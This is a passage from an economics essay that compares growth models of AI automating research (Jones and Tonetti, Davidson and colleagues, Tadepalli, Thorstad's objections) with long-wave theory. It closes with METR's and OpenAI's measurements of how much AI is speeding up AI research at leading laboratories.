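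One of those conditions concerns the rest of the economy. Suppose output equals A·K^α, where K is the stock of machines and α (alpha) is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1%. Better technology raises output, part of the output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research as well as more production. Trammell and Korinek show that growth accelerates if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, which is the same as:

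r + α > 1

The economy can therefore accelerate even if r is well below 1, as long as machines can do most of the work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an r of 0.32, so α has to be above 0.68. Capital receives about a third of income today, far below that threshold. If machines could replace workers everywhere and land were the only scarce input left, receiving 5% of income, α would be 0.95 and α + r would be 1.27.

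But this result requires automating farms, building sites and hospitals too. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if r is one third, automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth without a growing population. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5%.

Automated research could still produce a large temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. Research effort would jump and growth would rise, then slow as new ideas became harder to find. This scenario closely resembles a long wave, although Trammell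 and Korinek do not discuss long waves.

Forecasts based on such models vary. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year and gave it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrived. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu used the same threshold and estimated about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They advise against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

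### A network of research sectors

A single r cannot describe an economy in which software, chips and other fields improve one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) therefore model a network of research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns. They call growth "explosive" if it accelerates at any speed, and don't require it to exceed 30%.

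Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress or automation in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. Better software, for instance, can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more automated software researchers. In the economic loop, research raises output, and a richer economy can finance more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth accelerates if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas, even if no sector passes that threshold by itself.

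A simplified case with two sectors shows how this works. Suppose software research has an r of 0.8, so automating it alone would lead to a boom that fades. Suppose chip research has an r of 5, AI does 5% of it, and a fixed number of people do the rest. If better software and better chips both multiply the research that AI can do, and λ is again 1, each sector contributes its r times the share of its research that AI does:

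0.8 × 100% + 5 × 5% = 1.05

The total is above 1, so the two sectors accelerate together although neither would alone. The example assumes that the remaining human tasks do not slow the automated ones and that factories turn every new design into chips without delay. Although only a small share of chip research is automated, it contributes a lot because its returns are so high. Five per cent automation in a field with an r of one third would add less than 0.02.

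Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When they assume full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

This is the growth literature's clearest case against the long-wave pattern, because it requires so little automation outside one industry. Public institutions also took much longer than six years to adapt to earlier revolutions. But the six years begin only once people are no longer needed for any part of software research, and the simulation does not forecast when that will happen. A long-wave theorist could also question how quickly higher output would finance research, since companies must first build the new products and find customers for them, which took decades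 in earlier revolutions.

### Efficiency and capability

The basic formula treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under this formula, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The formula has the same problem when the researchers are copies of a mediocre AI.

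Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree, and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

Both kinds of progress are needed. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks people do. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each gets less computing power. Accelerating growth therefore has two thresholds instead of one. Efficiency and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research output must each double more than once for every doubling of cumulative research. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines the pace of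 growth.

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data. AI efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates, on a logarithmic scale, gives an efficiency return of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. For capability he uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, on the length of the tasks AI completes with 50% probability, measured in human working time. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then estimates from the mix of short and long tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The resulting capability return is 3.45.

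Both figures are above 1 but very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs and found that both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37% only efficiency fell short, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. He warns that the data are too poor to treat the 49% as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress matters most, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

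When the efficiency return is so close to 1, an explosion and a fading boom are hard to tell apart. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, a return of 1.07 makes efficiency reach infinity after about 23 years. With a return of 0.99, growth slows forever, but so gradually that the tenth doubling still takes less than 13 months. After 50 years, efficiency would have doubled 43 times, growing by a factor of almost nine trillion. Growth on that path technically matures, as the long-wave pattern requires, but far too slowly for the pattern to describe the first half-century.

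Tadepalli's model could understate the effect of AI because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely efficient at that task. It also leaves some tasks to people at every stage, so it does not apply to fully automated research. However, the model may overstate growth because it omits the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### Thorstad's objections

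In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that its supporters assume extraordinary growth without extraordinary evidence, and one of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, leaving harder ones even for a better angler.

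Thorstad is right that AI would face harder problems as it advanced, but the growth models already include this as β. He replies that even slightly diminishing returns become a serious obstacle over many rounds of improvement. They do, but the number of researchers compounds as well. At r = 1.2, each doubling also doubles the research effort but makes further progress only about 1.8 times as hard. At r = 0.7, the effort still doubles, but progress becomes 2.7 times as hard. Whether diminishing returns prevent acceleration therefore depends on how steep they are.

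Thorstad's point that a good start proves little about later growth is harder to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers had supported the idea of an intelligence explosion by citing Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person, in Chalmers's view, led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that, unless the exponent is assumed to be constant, no finite record of returns can show whether growth will explode.

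The strongest reply from the long-wave side is that the models treat r as constant, whereas Perez's account of maturity amounts to a fall in r as a technology uses up its possibilities. Suppose r is 1.2 for ten doublings and then drops to 0.7. The first ten doublings take just over six years, exactly as they would at the start of an explosion, and the next ten take about 21. AI would improve about a millionfold in 27 years, with a rapid acceleration followed by a long slowdown.

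Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. But Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. The same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent, so the objection depends on the choice of scale. It is also weaker against models that measure efficiency, since twice the efficiency allows twice as many copies. Twice as many copies may not make twice as many discoveries, however, which is why Tadepalli adds capability.

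### Computing power and the length of each cycle

Most of these models of whether software can improve itself assume a fixed number of chips. The assumption is conservative in one respect, because companies would surely buy more chips during a boom. But AI research consists largely of experiments, and a million virtual researchers sharing the same chips cannot each run a large one.

If a 1% increase in either ideas or experiments raised research output by 0.5%, a fixed supply of experiments would cut an r of 1.2 to 0.6, and growth would slow down instead of accelerating. Better software would restore part of the loss because it makes some experiments need less computing power. Tadepalli cites estimates of how well computing power and research labour can replace each other, and they range from not at all to quite easily, so nobody yet knows how serious this obstacle is.

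Growth is also limited by the time it takes to build each new AI system. In the formula, each improvement speeds up research at once, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of each cycle the generation time. He proves that growth can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, fast enough for an infinite number of generations to fit into a finite period. If a generation always takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each brings a finite improvement, so growth can still accelerate but can't become infinite in a finite time.

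Generation times range from seconds, for changes to the software that surrounds a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord doubts that they could drive an explosion alone. He considers the following sequence plausible:

1. Human researchers improve AI exponentially, as before.
2. AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls, and growth accelerates.
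3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and AI improves exponentially at a much faster rate.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the whole path turns out to have been an S-curve.

This sequence includes both the acceleration that growth economists predict and the maturity that long-wave theorists expect. The two groups would disagree mainly about how much changes before the last stage.

### Profits and customers

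Faster innovation leaves companies less time to earn back the cost of each project, as in the model by Bazzichi and colleagues. Trammell and Korinek describe growth models inspired by Schumpeter in which this limits the pace of innovation even when research is cheap, because at some point companies stop paying for improvements. Aghion and colleagues include one such model in which partly automating research reduces growth. In that model, automation speeds up one stage of invention, which shortens the time companies can profit from another stage and discourages them from investing in it.

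A company that uses AI to improve its own AI can benefit from each advance without selling it, so this obstacle matters less for that company than for the spread of new products through the economy, on which a technological revolution depends.

The basic equations leave out saturated markets. They treat everything the economy produces as consumed or invested, so output can grow a thousandfold without running out of buyers. Demand for a particular product does run out, as Perez's example of washing machines shows. Growth economists would answer that people then spend their money on something else, as they have over the past two centuries. But in Perez's account the switch takes time, and the slowdown is that interval. A growth model that omits the interval cannot show that AI would remove it.

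### Physical limits

Thorstad emphasises that physical limits can arrive early. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, tightly packed circuits overheat, and new chip factories need materials, equipment and energy that take time to assemble. He expects self-improving AI to run into such constraints, as Moore's law has.

For the economy as a whole, the limits seem further away. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for a thousandfold expansion of energy use and estimate that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that world output could grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use energy or land more efficiently. That growth would take more than 230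 years at 2% a year, but less than 18 years at 30%.

Construction might be too slow to allow such rates. China's economy has grown about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% in its best years, so 30% growth would require factories, power stations and chips to multiply twice as fast as they ever have there. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help build them and that physical bottlenecks are unlikely to rule out explosive growth.

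A scarce resource could also limit the growth rate long before output stops rising. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which machines do all the work, land receives 5% of income, and technology improves at a steady rate. Growth no longer accelerates, but settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. If technology improved by 1% a year, the economy would grow by 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when capital's share of income is a third. Growth could continue at that pace for decades only if land never became a stricter bottleneck than its small share of income suggests.

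Even explosive growth would eventually level off, as long-wave theorists expect, but the resulting S-curve would be much larger than those in their theory. At recent growth rates, world output roughly quadruples over a 50-year wave. In this model, it would grow a hundredfold in less than half that time.

What happens after the slowdown depends on which limit AI reaches. Ord distinguishes the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data from the limits of intelligence itself. If progress stopped because silicon chips could not be improved further, a different kind of computer could start another S-curve, and the succession of revolutions would continue. But if it stopped because the economy was already using most of the Earth's sunlight and land, the next revolution would have little room to grow on this planet.

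## A growth model in which unautomated tasks slow growth

AI could become far better at research without making the economy grow much faster if other work could not keep up. In 1986, a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of weak links, which are tasks that are needed for the final result and limit it however well the other tasks are done. Research has weak links too. In Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

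In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth model in which both ordinary production and research consist of such tasks. Automation makes growth accelerate in this model, but slowly. The figures below are from the March 2026 version, with some updates from slides Jones showed in May. Jones and Tonetti released a newer working paper on 23 November 2026, and its figures may differ.

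### Two tasks that need each other

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task's relative price falls by 1%, buyers use σ% more of it relative to other tasks. At σ = 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.3, so every task is essential.

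Their formula covers a very large number of tasks, but two equally important ones are enough to show how it works:

Y = (½ · Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to Y = 2/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), which is also the formula for the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length. A traveller who covers the first leg instantly averages only twice the speed of the second leg, because the second leg still takes as long as before.

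Suppose machines do the first task and get 10% better every year, while people do the second and never improve.

| Years | Amount of first task | Total output | Share of spending on first task | Its contribution to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | about 5 points |
| 7 | 2 | 1.33 | 33% | about 3.3 points |
| 24 | 10 | 1.82 | 9% | about 0.9 points |
| 48 | 100 | 1.98 | 1% | about 0.1 points |

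Although the machines never slow down, total output follows the S-curve 2/(1 + e^(−0.095t)), which starts at 1, half its ceiling of 2. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling is only 1.35.

### Unlimited software

The same reasoning gives the gain from making any group of tasks unlimited while everything else stays as it is. If the group accounts for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

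Software makes up about 2% of American output. At σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore raise output by about 2%, the figure Jones still used in his May slides. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be a little under 1%.

Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of half of all paid work, roughly the cognitive half, which receives a third of national income. In this case, the gain in output depends heavily on σ. Output rises by about 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and it more than triples at σ = 0.75.

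Nobody has measured σ for tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily companies replace workers with machines, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. Companies in those studies can switch tasks from people to machines, so σ should be lower when the division of tasks is fixed. The shrinking share of income that goes to computing also suggests a value below 1.

These are one-off gains, and they leave out any effect on research. The 2% figure also covers only what software does today. An AI that learned to manage warehouses or run experiments would take over tasks outside that 2%, so the relevant share would be larger. The calculation is a good answer to the claim that free code alone would transform the economy, but it is little help in judging the effect of an AI that keeps moving into new kinds of work.

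### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti use American history to estimate how quickly machines have moved into new work and what this contributed. They split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The improvements are yearly gains at individual tasks. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything unrelated to automation. For private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. Nearly all the growth came from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

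Replacing a worker with a machine doesn't raise productivity at first, because companies switch when the two cost the same. Productivity rises later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti measure this effect by calculating how much growth would have been lost if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks.

| Sector | Period | Productivity growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Lead of machines over people (at least) | Growth lost without further automation (at least) |
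|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The column on automated tasks is the weak point. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far each was automated. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti rightly call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private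 business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Even without these data, it is plausible that machines improve faster than people, but the forecasts depend on the exact gap, which is not well established.

### Baumol's cost disease and maturity

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Jones (2025) takes this to mean that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve, however well the economy does other things.

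The two-task example illustrates this disease. After 48 years the machines do a hundred times as much, but they account for only 1% of spending and add almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti get a similar result when they stop automation in 1950 in their model. Capital's share of income falls from 35% to practically zero by 2023, whereas the actual share that year was 42%.

A technological revolution can mature this way even if its technologies still have potential. In Perez's account, revolutions mature because improvements become harder to find and markets fill up. In this model, improvement can continue at full speed, but the improved tasks become so cheap that further gains add little to growth. The effect resembles a saturated market, since people buy more as the price falls, but not enough more to keep their spending up. AI that constantly renewed its own technical potential would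 avoid the kind of maturity Perez took from Julius Wolf, but it could still mature in this way.

Automating more tasks counters this slowdown. On this view, growth stayed near 2% because machines kept taking over work that earlier machines could not do. One could describe Perez's revolutions this way, with steam taking over heavy lifting, the assembly line much of manufacturing, and the computer calculation and filing, each adding less once it had reached the tasks it suited. But Jones and Tonetti don't discuss long waves, and their automation rate for private business is fairly stable from 1950 on, with a slight slowdown after 2000 and no obvious surge for the computer revolution.

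Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, in *Bottlenecks, Sectoral Imbalances, and the US Productivity Slowdown*, propose a related explanation for disappointing productivity growth since the 1970s. An industry's innovations depend on complementary ones among its suppliers, so rapid progress in electronics and information technology can be partly wasted if other industries fall behind. The slow decades they describe cover most of Perez's fifth revolution. She blames finance and politics for its missing golden age, while uneven innovation would be a technical cause. AI could cure or worsen that unevenness, depending on how evenly AI itself spreads.

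The model represents Perez's theory less well when it comes to new products. Its list of tasks is fixed, and inventions are only better ways of doing them, as a tractor is a better way to till soil. It therefore leaves out industries that sell something new, which in Perez's account fill and then saturate their markets. Jones and Tonetti tried a version with new products and report that many of the predictions were the same, but they have not published the details.

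### Forecasts to 2075 and beyond

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, research determines the pace of automation. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, and ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, which corresponds to an r of one third. Each 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4% better at their tasks and people 0.5% better at theirs. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

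In one of their two scenarios, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls this "Moore's Law Everywhere", although in the March version machines improve only 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, far less than the 35% annual growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

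| | AI continues past patterns | Machines improve everywhere as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income in the long run | grows by up to 19% a year | infinite before 2060 |

In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth never accelerated. The marked points on the growth chart in Jones's May slides are 0.1 percentage points higher than in the March version. The fast scenario changed more, with growth rates of 4.7%, then 7.3%, then 13%. A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor gives 2040 as the date for the 13% growth rate.

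The table covers the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti also consider two alternatives. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow scenario. If a few per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually drops to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the slow scenario, all three paths look the same for about 75 years.

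Whether growth explodes when some human work always remains depends on the strength of the flywheel, Φ (phi), which plays the part that r played in the simpler models. Above 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it, in which x is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ))/3%

The 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output, including population growth. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, Φ is just under 1. With the computer industry's x of about 4%, Φ is about 2.

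A modest change in σ can therefore determine the model's long-run outcome. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5, which gave Φ = 1.4 and infinite income after roughly 178 years. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, which reduced Φ to 0.95, and the slow scenario then led to steady growth of 19% a year in the very long run instead of infinite income. The forecast for 2060 changed much less, from 19% above trend to 13%. The near-term result is fairly robust to σ, but the results for the twenty-third century are too sensitive to it to deserve much weight.

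Neither scenario looks like a long wave. In the slow one, growth rises for at least 75 years, longer than the upswing of any Kondratiev cycle. In the fast one, growth rises until income becomes infinite. Growth falls back only if some tasks always need people. The economy then has a boom and a slowdown, as long-wave theory requires, but in the slow scenario the slowdown is more than 75 years away, and a later technological revolution could end it only by automating the remaining tasks.

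The slow scenario would also be easy to mistake for the old pattern. It raises growth by half a percentage point in about 50 years. The long wave that Korotayev and Tsirel found in world output raises or lowers growth by at least that much, so a downswing could hide the whole acceleration.

### How fast the remaining tasks will go

Jones and Tonetti's critics mostly accept that weak links slow growth but dispute how long they will last. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots should match typical workers at general labour around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti think some work will probably need people for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth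 requires. Once no human work is essential, people's slow improvement no longer limits growth through σ, though energy or materials could become the next weak link.

By ChatGPT's count, people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical pace of automating 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, cutting that share to 1% would take more than 170 years. Doing it in ten years would mean automating about a quarter of the remaining tasks each year, about fifteen times the historical pace. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data stop too early to show the effect. The data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't count as evidence against a change that came later.

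Still, the reply leaves out part of Baumol's point. The blogger argues that care for dementia patients, for example, might stay human without slowing growth, since nobody needs it to build more factories. But GDP includes the care people buy. If people became rich in goods and still wanted human care, they would spend a larger share of their money on it, and total output would grow more slowly even while the factories multiplied. Jones also points out that a successful demonstration can come long before widespread use. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

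*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises how the model represents research. The model has a single stock of ideas, which improves all tasks according to a fixed pattern. But companies have the strongest reason to automate whichever task is holding them back, because that is most profitable. A single stock of ideas also cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. And the formula for research is based on decades when people did the research, whereas AI might make earlier work easier to recombine and so change how quickly ideas get harder to find. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a kind of labour that companies can buy more of.

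The objection about incentives is weaker than it sounds, because companies have always wanted to remove their bottlenecks and the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. The more serious objection is that the model omits the loop from AI to better AI. That loop drives the model of Davidson and colleagues, whose six-year path to a singularity still holds when bottlenecks are added, provided AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti would not necessarily disagree, since growth also explodes in their model once the weak links are gone. The difference is that Jones and Tonetti fit the pace of automation to the past 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues treat a fast pace as a condition of their result.

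Jones has since worked on a model with much faster automation. According to a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he thought growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all weak links. According to the same translation, he went on leave from Stanford at the end of June 2026 to become a paid employee of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The essay was already in proof when the company approached him.

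*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would happen by 2030 under three assumptions about AI, using σ = 0.5. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% that year. Yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because physical tasks still slow research and extra research takes decades to produce results. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a likely minimum, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation and cannot produce the explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe.

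That scenario fits long-wave theory surprisingly well. Almost all of its growth comes from AI spreading through existing work, and Korinek and colleagues assume that both the range of tasks AI can do and its use in those tasks follow S-curves. The boom would presumably fade once AI had spread through most cognitive work, unless robots or automated research began to drive growth instead. They end the scenario at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

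Other economists expect a smaller boom. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable expectation for advanced economies. That would be at least double the long-run American rate, for about as long as the first half of a deployment period in Perez's scheme.

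## AI research done by AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

How soon growth speeds up in these models depends on how fast AI takes over research. Anthropic and OpenAI now have measurements of this from their own laboratories. AI research is also where a technology is most likely to renew its own potential, because a better AI system can help build the next one. Ord mentions small early examples, such as AI that found better methods of training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. By 2026 AI was contributing enough that outsiders asked whether the whole field was moving faster.

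### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit whose data on task lengths Tadepalli used, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its AI.

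METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many AI tests.

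| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row is the most relevant to long waves because they concern a technology rather than one company. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its speed-up look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

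METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, everything else would have raised it to only about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is less sure what started the acceleration in late 2025, when other causes probably contributed.

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-time jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. People achieved those gains by changing how they trained and ran the models. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes some of this faster progress.

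A single large improvement could also look like acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. He argues that unreleased models' scores rule this out. Adding the newest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The increase is small relative to the uncertainty, but a single jump should have made the estimate fall as more models were added.

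Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. In a letter of 4 December to Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, Anthropic's Pip White (2026) broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White declined to supply the full text and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify.

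According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which is the missing material most relevant to the study of long waves. The published figures show how fast the models improved, but provide much less evidence about whether each improvement was harder to find than the last.

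### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation, rather than faster growth in computing power, must be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

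In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

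At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

That makes the statement partly a forecast, and it is probably based on much of the same internal data that METR saw, so it only weakly confirms METR's estimate. It does show the company expects the faster pace to last, which a firm that saw its technology maturing would have no reason to say in its safety policy.

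### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the figure also depends on how much they trust the agents.

The success rate must follow something like an S-curve because it cannot pass 100%. Between March and October the ratio of successes to failures rose from 0.30 to 0.85, nearly threefold. If it rose by the same factor every seven months, the success rate would go from 46% to 71%, then 87%, then 95%. The gains would shrink even though the agents kept improving at the same pace. A slowdown in the success rate would therefore be a sign of maturity only if progress on longer tasks slowed too.

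Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

Agents' weakness at writing inference code could matter more than that code's share of the work suggests. Better inference code lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. Tadepalli finds that this kind of efficiency is more likely than the other kind he models to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, since it had the lower return in 80% of his simulations. If agents remain poor at inference code, people will continue to set the pace of an important part of the loop. But agents improved quickly over those seven months, and a 25%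 success rate in one month is not evidence of a lasting limit.

### How much research effort twice the speed takes

Doubling the speed of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra attributes progress to training compute (the computing power used to train models) and better software. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3. She estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast.

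Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If ideas and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, software progress rises with the square root of research labour, so doubling its speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate for tripling to about ten times because faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

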